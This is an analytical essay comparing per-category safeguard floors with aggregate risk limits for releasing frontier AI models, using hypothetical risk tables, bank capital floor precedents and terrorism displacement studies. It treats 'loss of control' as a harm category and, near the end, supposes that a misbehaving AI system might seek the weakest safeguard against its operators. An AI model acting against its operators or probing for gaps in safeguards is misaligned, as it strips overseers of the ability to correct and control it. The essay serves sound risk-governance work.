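# Minimum safeguards against AI harms, set by category or in total, when the risks are deeply uncertain

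## The choice between a floor for each harm and a limit on the total

A safety rule for a technology that can cause several kinds of serious harm can limit the risk of each kind, limit only the total risk, or do both. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and regulators with the power to forbid a model's release face this choice when they decide whether a new model can be released. Suppose people could use the model to help make a biological weapon or to attack computer networks, and the model itself might act in ways its operators cannot stop. Safeguards reduce these risks but do not remove them. If one of the three risks stays high while the other two are very low, a rule that limits each risk may forbid the release when a rule that limits only the total would allow it.

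In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such choices "go/no-go decisions", which also include whether to start a large training run. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems.) A company that goes ahead accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has written down a limit. It might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon by following the system's instructions.

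AI developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks individually and leave the criteria for the total absent or implicit, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists as unresolved whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Outside AI, US rocket launches once had a separate limit for each of three hazards and now have one limit for the three combined, according to Koessler and colleagues. The European Union's AI Act requires the systems it classes as high-risk to have acceptable residual risk both from each hazard and overall.

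### The terms

In safety work, risk usually combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place; engineers call the risk before safeguards inherent risk. A *harm category* is a group of ways harm could happen that a rule treats as one, such as biological misuse or cyberattack. The rule-maker chooses the groups, and could put all deaths into one category or use separate categories for deaths from biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

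A *category floor* is a minimum of protection that a rule requires in one harm category, whatever the protection in the others. It can take the form of required safeguards or of a maximum residual risk. (A higher floor of protection therefore means a lower maximum for risk.)

A floor stated as safeguards might require any model that can give substantial help with biological weapons to have filters that block such help and strong security against theft. An inspector can confirm that both are in place and test them without estimating how likely an attack is, but will not learn how much risk remains.

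A floor stated as a maximum residual risk limits what people care about and leaves the developer free to choose the safeguards, but somebody has to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates, so a regulator would need to examine each estimate and might have to make its own.

An *aggregate limit* is a maximum for the total residual risk across all categories. It always depends on estimates, because filters and security measures have no common unit for adding them up. A *combined rule* requires a system to meet every category floor and the aggregate limit. *Offsetting* means using low risk in one category to permit higher risk in another. Ziosi and colleagues cite an existing version from safety engineering, the principle "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction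 has taken place elsewhere.

People often confuse two further terms in AI policy. A *risk threshold* is a limit stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers required safeguards, such as the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its limits risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it defined them by what a model can do, which makes them capability thresholds.

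A capability threshold and the safeguards attached to it form a floor for one category of harm. A risk threshold can limit either the risk from one category or the total. Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because evaluators can measure a model's capabilities more easily than its risk. But capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

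Anyone who sets floors by capability alone may also unintentionally set them at quite different levels of risk in different categories, because the procedure does not put the categories on a common scale. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

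### Three systems under two rules

A small example with hypothetical numbers shows how the rules can give different results. Its categories are biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. A "severe event" is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This is OpenAI's definition of severe harm, as cited in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The definition is adequate for this example, but that assessment gave it only partial credit as a statement of how much risk a company will accept, because it does not specify how many thousands and OpenAI had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to it.

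The unit is expected severe events per 10,000 years, so a figure of 1 means roughly a one-in-10,000 chance of a severe event each year. The period is long only to keep the numbers readable, not because any system is expected to run for that long.

A rule-maker can add the expected numbers of events across categories even if the events are linked, as long as each event counts in only one category. A cyberattack by an AI system that has escaped control could fall into two categories, so the rule-maker must assign it to one of them. Counting events also gives every severe event the same weight, so a deadly attack counts the same as a very expensive one.

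Let the aggregate limit be 3 and let each category carry at most 1.

| System | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Total | Every category at most 1 | Every category at most 1.5 | Total at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| C | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

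System A passes both rules. System B has the same total risk but passes only the aggregate limit, because its biological risk is two and a half times the category maximum. Under the aggregate limit, B's very low risks from cyberattack and loss of control offset its high biological risk. Someone who cares only about the expected number of severe events has no reason to prefer A to B. Justifying the floor therefore requires another reason, such as concern about who bears the harm or doubt about the estimates.

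With category maxima of 1, the aggregate limit is redundant. Three categories at their maximum add up to exactly 3, so any system that passes all the floors also passes the total. If the regulator raises the category maximum to 1.5, System C passes every category but fails the aggregate limit, at 4.2. System B still fails at least one category but passes the aggregate limit.

The floors require the residual risk in each category, *r*, to be no more than that category's maximum, *m*, while the aggregate limit requires the *r*'s to sum to no more than *L*. If the *m*'s sum to *L* or less, meeting every floor guarantees meeting the aggregate limit. The reverse holds only if every *m* is at least *L*, in which case the floors add nothing. Otherwise, neither rule implies the other, and combining them is stricter than using either alone. With three equal maxima and a limit of 3, this happens when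 each maximum is above 1 and below 3.

This kind of combined rule still allows some offsetting. If the maximum for each category is 1.5 and the limit on the total is 3, a system that scores 1.4 for biological risk and 0.8 and 0.7 in the other two categories passes with a total of 2.9. Lower risk in those two categories allows more biological risk than an equal share of the limit would, but the floor caps it at 1.5.

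### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The example treats 0.9 and 1.4 as measured values. Whether anyone can measure such values for a real harm depends on what kind of ignorance we have about it.

The economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. His example of risk is champagne bottles that burst. A producer does not know which bottles will burst, but knows that a nearly constant proportion will, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or materials. Fire insurance also turns losses into a fixed cost, by grouping many buildings.

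*Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities nobody can reliably state. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the example of a manufacturer considering whether to expand his factory. He can do some calculation, but his situation differs so much from other people's that there are too few similar cases in which to count successes and failures.

Knight added two qualifications that matter for safety rules. He thought the difference was one of degree, with every gradation between a well-sorted group of insured buildings and a wholly unique judgment. He also observed that the manufacturer will form an estimate anyway, along with an estimate of how far to trust it, and that such an estimate has the same form as a probability, a fraction like the champagne producer's. An expert panel could likewise write "0.9 severe events per 10,000 years" for a harm that has never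 occurred, and readers could not tell from the figure alone which kind of ignorance lay behind it.

*Deep uncertainty* is a broader condition that includes disagreement. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) for the research institute RAND, defines it as when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into the model, and how to value the outcomes. Climate policy is one example. Greenhouse gases persist for decades or centuries and power plants run for decades, so an analysis has to look a century or more ahead, and in that time a new technology or a political upheaval could overturn any forecast. The parties also differ in their interests and values, and Lempert and colleagues expect each side to choose the probabilities that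 support the policy it already favours.

A developer and a regulator could each be fully confident in a precise probability and still face deep uncertainty together, because their probabilities differ and no evidence can settle the difference. They could also agree on every probability but disagree about how many billions of dollars of damage count as much as a thousand deaths. This second disagreement is serious for a limit on total harm, which needs a common unit, whereas floors can use a different unit in each category.

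### Why AI harms often fall outside measurable risk

There are few past cases of severe harm from AI. Koessler and colleagues give this as a main reason why risk estimates for frontier AI are unreliable, because estimators have to rely mostly on modelling and expert judgment. Many of the harms are also improbable and very large, which makes them hard to estimate in any field. Researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about hostile groups and weak points in society, so the available information is divided between them. Data on near misses and small-scale harm could improve the estimates, but estimating the frequency of severe incidents from that of small ones still requires a model on which the parties may disagree.

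Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that catastrophic AI risk involves a deeper uncertainty than the one Knight described. On their reading, Knightian uncertainty assumes that people can list the possible events and lack only the probabilities. They divide catastrophic AI events into those that have occurred, those that someone has imagined but that have not occurred, and those that nobody has yet imagined. By contrast, when a new medicine may damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, but not how often the medicine causes it. An AI harm that nobody has imagined is missing from every category estimate and therefore from the total, so both rules understate the risk. Some safeguards, such as restricted access to a model, might reduce an unimagined harm by accident.

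Carpenter and colleagues list climate change and medicines among the fields with established measures and models, whereas Lempert and colleagues use climate policy to show the difficulties of conventional decision analysis under deep uncertainty. These positions are compatible, since scientists may be able to give a useful probability for a rise in sea level while nobody can give one for the success of a century of energy policy. Similarly, AI researchers can measure how often a filter fails in testing, but they may not be able to measure how often such failures will lead to a severe attack.

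The law professor Matthew Tokson accepts that the risks of AI are uncertain but argues that estimates of them have some basis. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) breaks the scenario of human extinction into components that have precedents. AI systems already outperform people in narrow domains such as chess, existing systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and humans and invasive species have driven less capable species to extinction. An estimator can assign a probability to each component and multiply them. Tokson concludes that governments may regulate before anyone has exact figures, and he favours choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, one of several rules for deciding without reliable probabilities.

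His argument persuasively supports acting on rough estimates, but it supports offsetting much less. If each of three component estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27. An estimate that rough is still good enough to distinguish a one-in-ten danger from a one-in-a-million danger, but not System A from System C, whose category figures differ by a factor of about 1.6.

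Evidence is also scarcer for some categories than for others. Researchers have begun to build quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattack that start from a baseline without AI, and Ziosi and colleagues report one approach that its developers have applied to nine such models. But they note that there is no relevant historical data for loss of control. This matters for System B, which is permitted a high biological risk partly because its figure for loss of control is 0.1, the number in the table that a real assessor would find hardest to support.

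## How a limit on total risk works and what it allows

To apply a limit on total risk, an assessor must choose a common unit, estimate the residual risk in each category, account for links between the categories, add the figures and compare the sum with the limit. Category floors require at most one estimate and one comparison per category.

### Putting different harms in one unit

The earlier example counted all severe events equally, whether they killed people or only cost money. If that is too crude, we have to value one kind of harm in terms of another, such as deaths in terms of money. Economists usually do this with the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying.

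In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) cite estimates of the value of a life that range from 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption. Using a value of six, they calculate that the death of some fraction of the population is as bad as losing at least five times that fraction of consumption. A pandemic that killed 1% of people would therefore be as bad as a fall in consumption of at least 5%. The range of published estimates alone allows a roughly threefold disagreement about how heavily to weigh deaths against money.

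Loss of control is harder to value, because the term describes a way that harm comes about rather than the harm itself. An assessor can translate it into expected deaths and economic damage, but that leaves out people's loss of the ability to correct the situation afterwards, which may be the main reason they fear losing control. No market sets a price for that ability, so somebody has to decide how many deaths it is worth, and an assessor who doesn't decide is in effect valuing it at zero.

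The estimates also have to be of the same kind. If the biological team reports a cautious upper estimate and the cyber team reports its best guess, their sum is neither cautious nor a best guess. The same problem arises if one team assumes that the safeguards work as designed and another allows for failures. Floors can still work despite such differences, if each category's maximum suits how its team makes estimates.

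### Links between categories

Links between categories change the probability that at least one event occurs, but not the expected number of events. Suppose each of six categories has a 1% chance of a severe event in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year with no event is 0.99⁶, or 94.1%, so the chance of at least one is 5.9%. If the six events always coincide, perhaps because the same security failure causes them all, the chance is 1%. If no two can happen in the same year, the chance is 6%, which is the sum of the six probabilities and the highest value possible.

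| Six risks of 1% a year | At least one event | Two or more events | Expected number of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Independent | 5.9% | 0.15% | 0.06 |
| Always coincide | 1% | 1% | 0.06 |

In all three cases, every category stays within a 1% limit. A regulator who wanted to hold the chance of any severe event to 1% a year, but checked only individual categories, could allow nearly six times that chance without noticing. With 20 independent categories, each at 1%, the chance would be 18%.

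In the bottom row of the table, one year in a hundred brings six severe events together, and emergency services that could cope with one might collapse under six. The row looks the safest only if one reads the first column of figures alone. A limit on the chance of at least one event would favour this system, while a limit on the expected number of events would treat all three rows alike. To penalise the coinciding risks, a regulator would have to limit expected damage and recognise that six simultaneous events may do more than six times the damage of one.

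Safeguards can link categories too. Martin and Pindyck consider a policy against nuclear terrorism that also prevents bioterrorism. They treat the two as a single catastrophe that occurs at their combined rate and causes sometimes nuclear and sometimes biological damage. Strong security around an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has a similar effect because it hinders thieves whatever they plan to do. An assessor who looks at one category at a time sees only part of the benefit. A safeguard in one category can also raise the risk in another, if the attackers it blocks switch to that category.

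After these steps, adding the risks is easy. Comparing the total with the limit also assumes that a unit of risk is equally acceptable wherever it comes from. Those who accept that assumption can make a strong efficiency argument for a limit on total risk.

### What a floor costs

Suppose that without safeguards a system's biological risk is 8 and its cyber risk is 4, in expected severe events per 10,000 years. One unit of spending halves the biological risk, two units halve the cyber risk, and each further halving costs the same again. The developer has 4 units to spend. If it spends *x* of them on biological safeguards and the rest on cyber safeguards, the total residual risk is

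8 × 2^(−*x*) + 4 × 2^(−(4 − *x*)/2).

The total is smallest when *x* is about 2.67. The residual risks are then 1.26 for biological misuse and 2.52 for cyberattack, for a total of 3.78. At this point, spending a little more on either category would reduce the total by the same amount, so the developer gains nothing by moving money between them. The cyber risk is twice as high as the biological risk because it costs twice as much to halve.

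Now suppose a regulator requires each residual risk to be at most 2. The developer has to halve the biological risk twice, which takes 2 units, and the cyber risk once, which takes the other 2, leaving a total risk of 4.0. The floors make the system about 6% riskier in total for the same money. A developer facing only an aggregate limit of 4.0 could have met it by spending about 3.75 units instead of 4.

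A 6% increase in total risk is small, and many people would accept it to keep any one risk from growing large. But the increase depends on how much the categories differ in cost. If halving the cyber risk cost ten units and the developer had 12 to spend, a maximum of 2 for each risk would again give a total of 4.0, which is 47% higher than the 2.71 that the best division of the money would give.

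The penalty disappears when spending is equally effective in both categories. If biological risk starts at 8, cyber risk starts at 4, and one unit of spending halves either, then 4 units reduce total risk most when 2.5 go to biological safeguards and 1.5 to cyber safeguards. The category with the higher starting risk receives more money, and both are left with a risk of 1.41. A common maximum of 1.41 or more therefore does not raise the total.

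The residual risks become equal only if every category receives some spending, which may not happen when the budget is small. With only half a unit, the developer should spend all of it on the biological risk, which falls to 5.66 while the cyber risk stays at 4.

The efficiency argument against equal maxima therefore depends on someone knowing that the same spending on safeguards reduces risk more in one category than in another. A regulator who has no idea which category's risk is cheaper to reduce has no particular reason to depart from equal maxima, although equal maxima may turn out to be costly. An aggregate limit leaves that judgment to the developer, who probably knows more about the costs but also profits from a low estimate of whichever risk is expensive to reduce.

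### Why large safety projects cannot be judged one at a time

The developer in this example has a fixed budget, but a government may have to decide how much to spend and against which catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck show that averting all of them may be a mistake even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

Their simplest case has two periods and two catastrophes, both certain to strike in the later period unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so only a quarter would remain if both struck. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption in both periods. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, a formula under which each further loss hurts more than the one before. (It corresponds to a "risk aversion" of 2 in the economists' usual scale.)

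If society averts neither, consumption is 1 now and 0.25 later, and total welfare is −5. If it averts one, consumption is 0.65 now and 0.325 later, and welfare is −4.62. If it averts both, consumption is 0.4225 in both periods and welfare is −4.73. Averting both is better than doing nothing, but averting only one is best.

An ordinary cost-benefit test misses this. People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe, and averting each costs 35%, so both projects pass. But people would give up only 60%, not 80%, to avert both. Once they have averted one, they would give up at most 33% of what they have left to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it costs.

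A second catastrophe can also raise the value of averting the first. If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up 33% to avert it, and the project would fail the test. The second threat raises this to 40%, because people who expect to be poorer have more to fear from a further loss. A project's worth therefore depends on which other dangers remain and which ones society is already paying to remove.

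Starting with the most serious catastrophe and working down the list does not solve the problem either. In another of their cases, one catastrophe costs a third of consumption to avert and is worth half of consumption. Two smaller ones cost 20% each and are worth 37.5% each. To compare sets of projects, Martin and Pindyck convert each project's worth *w* into a benefit, *B* = 1/(1 − *w*) − 1, and each cost *t* into *K* = 1/(1 − *t*) − 1. (These forms again assume a risk aversion of 2.) Society should then choose the set with the highest value of

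(1 + the sum of the *B*'s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)'s).

Averting the two smaller catastrophes and leaving the large one gives the best score, 1.41, compared with 1.37 for averting all three and 1.33 for averting only the large one. The projects' benefits add together, while their costs multiply because each project takes its share from an economy that the others have already made poorer.

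The right choice also depends on the level of risk aversion, which is a value judgment. Martin and Pindyck regard it as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value. They apply their method to seven catastrophes, using rough figures that they describe as speculative for terrorism. With a risk aversion of 2, society should avert five of the seven, including bioterrorism but not climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With a risk aversion of 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though the benefit of averting each of those three still exceeds its cost.

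These results count in one respect against requiring a floor in every category, since the best policy may leave a whole category untreated. But the best policy depends on how costs rise. In the spending example, each successive reduction removes less risk per unit of money, so it is better to spread the money across categories. Martin and Pindyck also examine a case where alleviating a catastrophe in two steps costs the same as making the same reduction all at once. In that case, apart from coincidental ties, society should alleviate at most one catastrophe partially and treat every other one completely or not at all.

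The results give only limited support to an aggregate limit. Martin and Pindyck look for the policy with the greatest welfare, and that policy need not keep the sum of the risks below any particular maximum. The effect they describe also matters only when the projects are together large relative to the economy. A single developer's spending on filters and security is tiny by that standard, so the argument applies more to a government's entire programme against catastrophes than to the release of one model. Martin and Pindyck also treat the average frequency of each catastrophe as known.

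### How bank regulators chose a floor on the total

Bank regulators have debated in detail whether to set minimums by category or for the total, and they had far better data than anyone has for AI. A bank's capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. International rules require a bank to have total capital of at least 8% of its "risk-weighted assets", a figure that counts risky lending more heavily than safe lending. The rules express credit risk (borrowers not repaying), market risk (falling prices) and operational risk (such as fraud or failed systems) in this one unit. A higher figure means the bank must hold more capital, so high numbers mean more protection here, unlike in the earlier examples.

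Banks can calculate the figure with a standardised approach set by regulators or, with permission, use their own models for some risks. The models often give much lower requirements, and different banks' models give different results for the same loans. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes an exercise in which regulators asked 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. For 22 of the banks, the differences would have changed a 10% capital ratio by no more than one percentage point, but for outliers the change would have been as much as two points in either direction. A later study of actual portfolios found average risk weights for home loans ranging from 5% to 80%, although some of that range reflected real differences between the loans.

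The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the international standards, responded with a plan to limit how far a model could reduce a bank's capital requirement below the standardised figure. Its consultation paper, *Capital floors* (2014), argues that banks profit from optimistic models and that even a model built in good faith can suffer from scarce data, measurement error or changes that do not show up in past losses. The Committee asked whether the minimum should apply to each major category of risk or only to the total.

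The difference is clearest for a bank whose model gives high risk estimates in one category and low estimates in another. In this hypothetical case, both rules use 72.5% of the standardised requirement, the percentage the Committee later adopted.

| | Bank's own model | Standardised approach | 72.5% of standardised | Requirement under category rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 900 | 1,000 | 725 | 900 |
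| Market risk | 40 | 200 | 145 | 145 |
| Total | 940 | 1,200 | 870 | 1,045 |

Under the aggregate rule, the requirement is the higher of 940 and 870, which is 940. The bank's model puts market risk at a fifth of the standardised figure, but the rule does not raise it, because the high requirement for credit risk keeps the total above the minimum. The category rule takes the higher figure in each row, which gives a total of 1,045, about 11% more. Someone who suspects the market-risk model is wrong will prefer the category rule, while someone who trusts it will see the extra 105 as waste.

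The Basel Committee likewise noted that category floors do not allow offsetting across types of risk and generally constrain banks more than an aggregate floor does. At the same percentage, a category rule can never require less capital than an aggregate rule, because a surplus in one category cannot make up for a shortfall in another. A category rule would therefore need a lower percentage to produce the same amount of capital. The Committee also noted that an aggregate floor could allow a large reduction in a single category, for example when a bank uses a model for market risk and the standardised approach for credit risk. An aggregate floor might, however, be easier to explain.

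The British Bankers' Association reported in its reply (BBA 2015) that some of its members favoured an aggregate floor and others favoured category floors. An aggregate floor would be simpler, would make banks easier to compare, and would allow for diversification, since losses in different categories may not arrive together. Category floors would be easier to calibrate if the boundaries between categories were clear, because nobody would need to estimate the correlation between them. The association opposed even narrower floors for each class of loan or other asset.

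Four international finance associations, IIF, GFMA, ISDA and CREFC (2015), doubted that new floors were necessary. They took no final position on the design, but most of their member banks leaned towards an aggregate floor because it would leave banks freer to follow their own view of each risk. The associations acknowledged that an aggregate floor might affect banks differently depending on their mix of business, and that category floors would let supervisors intervene more precisely. They also objected that setting the two designs to require the same capital "on average" would hide large differences between individual banks.

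They also replied that a bank has little reason to keep improving its risk management once a floor binds. In the example above, the bank gains nothing under the category rule by reducing its modelled market risk below 145, but under the aggregate rule every reduction helps until the total reaches 870. Similarly, an AI developer with a maximum risk for each category would gain nothing under the rule by going below a maximum. Under an aggregate limit, it could take more risk elsewhere in return, but if it did, total risk would not fall.

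The Committee chose the aggregate design. Its secretary-general, William Coen, confirmed the decision publicly, according to the Risk.net article *Basel opts for aggregate bank capital output floor*. The rule was part of the December 2017 package. Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, a bank must use either the total from its normal approaches, including its approved models, or 72.5% of the total from standardised approaches alone, whichever is higher.

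The choice of design makes little difference in the rule's own worked example. A bank's normal approaches give 62 for credit risk, 2 for market risk and 12 for operational risk, a total of 76. The standardised figures are 124, 4 and 12, a total of 140. The bank must therefore use 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. Applying the same percentage to each category separately would give 104.8, because the surplus in operational risk could no longer offset part of the shortfall in the other two. A category rule set at about 70% would require the same 101.5. The difference is small because the bank's models reduce the figures for credit and market risk by the same proportion.

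The adopted rule adds the three categories without measuring how they are correlated, so a bank's requirement is no lower because a bad year for its loans might be a good year for its trading. Capital requirements cover losses in bad years, and adding them is roughly equivalent to assuming that the bad years coincide. The rule therefore leaves out the diversification that the BBA hoped an aggregate floor would recognise, although a bank can still use a surplus in one category to offset a shortfall in another.

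The Basel Committee combined its limit on the total with restrictions on particular models. It had already planned to restrict models for some kinds of exposure, such as loans that default so rarely that there is little data on them. Arnal and Lannoo report that the final package barred banks from using the most advanced credit models for loans to large companies and other banks, and from using any internal credit model for shareholdings. Operational risk now has only a standardised approach. Banks can still offset one category against another, but the rules have removed some of the least reliable estimates. An AI regulator following this precedent would also need an independent figure for each category, like the one the standardised approach provides, to check the developer's own figure against.

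Checking banks' internal models has not been enough. The European Central Bank reviewed these models between 2016 and 2021, made more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12% for the models it reviewed. Arnal and Lannoo point out that considerable variation remained afterwards, and consider an aggregate backstop necessary alongside the review of individual models.

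The floor was under renewed pressure in 2026. The European Union is phasing it in, at 55% of the standardised total in 2026 and rising to the full 72.5% from 2030. At 55%, the bank in the worked example would need a figure of 77, just above the 76 its normal approaches produce. With some exceptions, the EU applies the floor to individual subsidiaries as well as to whole banking groups, which limits offsetting between parts of the same group.

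In a consultation on the competitiveness of European banks, the European Commission asked whether to raise the 72.5% floor, lower it or make it more sensitive to risk. The European Banking Federation supports a more risk-sensitive floor and, less strongly, a lower one. It also wants the floor to apply only to whole banking groups. Arnal and Lannoo argue for keeping the percentage because a lower one would again let capital ratios depend too heavily on each bank's modelling choices. They also see no evidence that capital requirements have restricted lending in the euro area.

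By contrast, the United States' March 2026 proposal for its largest banks has no general floor of 72.5%. It would remove most internal models for credit and operational risk, leaving less for such a floor to constrain. Banks could still use models for market risk. Arnal and Lannoo warn that a bank might, with its supervisor's approval, use the standardised figure when it is lower than the result of its own model, which would reverse that figure's usual role.

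## How separate floors work and what they protect

Regulators have a reason to require a minimum safeguard in every category because some of the people who might misuse an AI system would look for its weakest safeguard. Borrowers who default, by contrast, are not looking for the type of risk against which their bank holds the least capital. Three other reasons for separate minimums apply even to accidents: estimates can be wrong, different harms can fall on different people, and some losses are permanent.

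### Attackers who choose the least protected route

Suppose an attacker can make only one attack, can see how well each route is defended, and wants to do as much damage as possible. The *exposure* in a harm category is the average damage from an attack there, including attacks that fail. The attacker picks the category with the largest exposure, so the expected loss equals that exposure rather than the sum across categories.

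Suppose one system has exposures of 6, 1 and 1 in three categories, and another has 3, 3 and 3. Their totals are 8 and 9, so a limit of 8.5 on the total would allow the first system and forbid the second, even though the attacker does 6 units of damage to the first and only 3 to the second. A limit of 3 on the largest exposure would forbid the first and allow the second. This is the same as limiting every category to 3, because the largest exposure is at most 3 exactly when all of them are.

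Exposure differs from residual risk, which also includes how likely an attack is. If an assessor could predict the attacker's choice, they would put the first system's residual risks at 6, 0 and 0, and a limit on the total would work well. But the likelihood of each attack depends on the safeguards in every category, so the biological team cannot estimate its risk without knowing what the cyber team has done.

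Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, criticise a US government assessment of bioterrorism on these grounds. Experts had supplied fixed probabilities for the terrorists' decisions, which makes no sense if terrorists can observe the defences and respond. Brown and colleagues instead choose the defence that minimises the damage from the attacker's best response. Two of the defences in their numerical example have these expected damages, before any emergency response:

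| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average with fixed probabilities | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence costing 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Defence costing 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.35 | 8 |

The averages use hypothetical expert probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45% for the three attacks. The cheaper defence looks better on those figures, but it does nothing to hinder the first attack. An attacker who notices this will do 10 units of damage, compared with at most 8 under the other defence.

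The political scientist Robert Powell worked out the general theory. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) analyses how a defender should divide resources among sites, including when some spending, such as on intelligence, protects them all. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell 2009) shows that a defender who must commit first should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently.

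This supports floors, but not necessarily equal ones. The defender limits the attacker's gain, which may not match the damage. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) gives the example of the Statue of Liberty, which may attract terrorists out of proportion to the deaths and economic losses an attack there would cause.

The model also changes how floors compare with minimizing total risk. In the earlier spending example, setting maxima of 2 raised the total risk by about 6%, because the division of money with the lowest total left a cyber risk of 2.52. If those figures had been exposures, an attacker could have done 26% more damage under that division than under the one that met the maxima.

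### How readily attackers switch

The best-known evidence that attackers switch methods comes from airports. US airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. Fortifying embassies likewise reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

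CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates research on crime prevention, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades as Enders and Sandler, so the review gives their findings only weak independent support. A summary by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

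Later work found less switching. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied groups that had attacked aviation before the metal detectors arrived. Some kinds of attack replaced others, but the detectors also had benefits beyond the attacks they were meant to stop. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether the security measures after September 2001 shifted attacks on American targets to other countries. Attacks fell inside and outside the United States. Their explanation is that most foreign groups hostile to the United States fight local conflicts, and few can operate far from home.

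Skills and resources also limit switching. Historians cited in *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2019) observe that modern terrorists rely almost exclusively on guns and bombs. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) says that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have not been cost-effective for terrorists because the materials are hard to obtain and turn into weapons, and trying to do so increases the risk of detection.

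A hijacker can turn to kidnapping with much the same people and weapons, but a criminal who writes malware cannot easily start growing pathogens. The attacker model therefore fits a choice between routes to a biological attack better than a choice between biological attacks and cyberattacks. AI could make switching fields easier if it supplied the expertise that an attacker lacked in the new one.

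Equal exposures can be safer even if only some attackers can switch categories. Suppose a fraction *s* of attackers can choose any category, and the rest are divided evenly among the three and cannot move. The expected damage per attack is then *s* times the largest exposure plus (1 − *s*) times the average exposure. For exposures of 6, 1 and 1, this is 6*s* + 2.67(1 − *s*). A system with exposures of 3, 3 and 3 has an expected damage of 3, so it is safer if more than 10% of attackers can switch. If the uneven system's exposures were 4, 1 and 1, more than half of attackers would have to be able to switch.

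*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates intentional from unintentional AI risks. Accidents do not adapt to safeguards, so adding up their expected harm is reasonable. Loss of control does not fit neatly into either group, because an AI system that acts against its operators might search for the weakest safeguard even though no person intends the harm.

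Even an attacker who stays in one category may respond to better protection. In Zhuang and Bier's model in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2007), extra defence can make an attacker try less hard because attacking has become less worthwhile, or try harder to make up for the lower chance of success. If the attacker tries harder, a floor achieves less than tests of the safeguard would suggest.

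### When one estimate is too low

Underestimating a risk does more damage when developers can offset higher risk in one category with lower risk in another. Suppose a total limit of 3 covers three categories, and the developer puts the risk from loss of control at 0.1 when it is really 1. The developer can let the other two risks rise to 1.45 each and report a total of 3.0, but the true total is 3.9. With a maximum of 1 in each category, the true total would be at most 3. The estimate for loss of control would still be wrong, but the developer could not use it to justify more risk in the other two categories.

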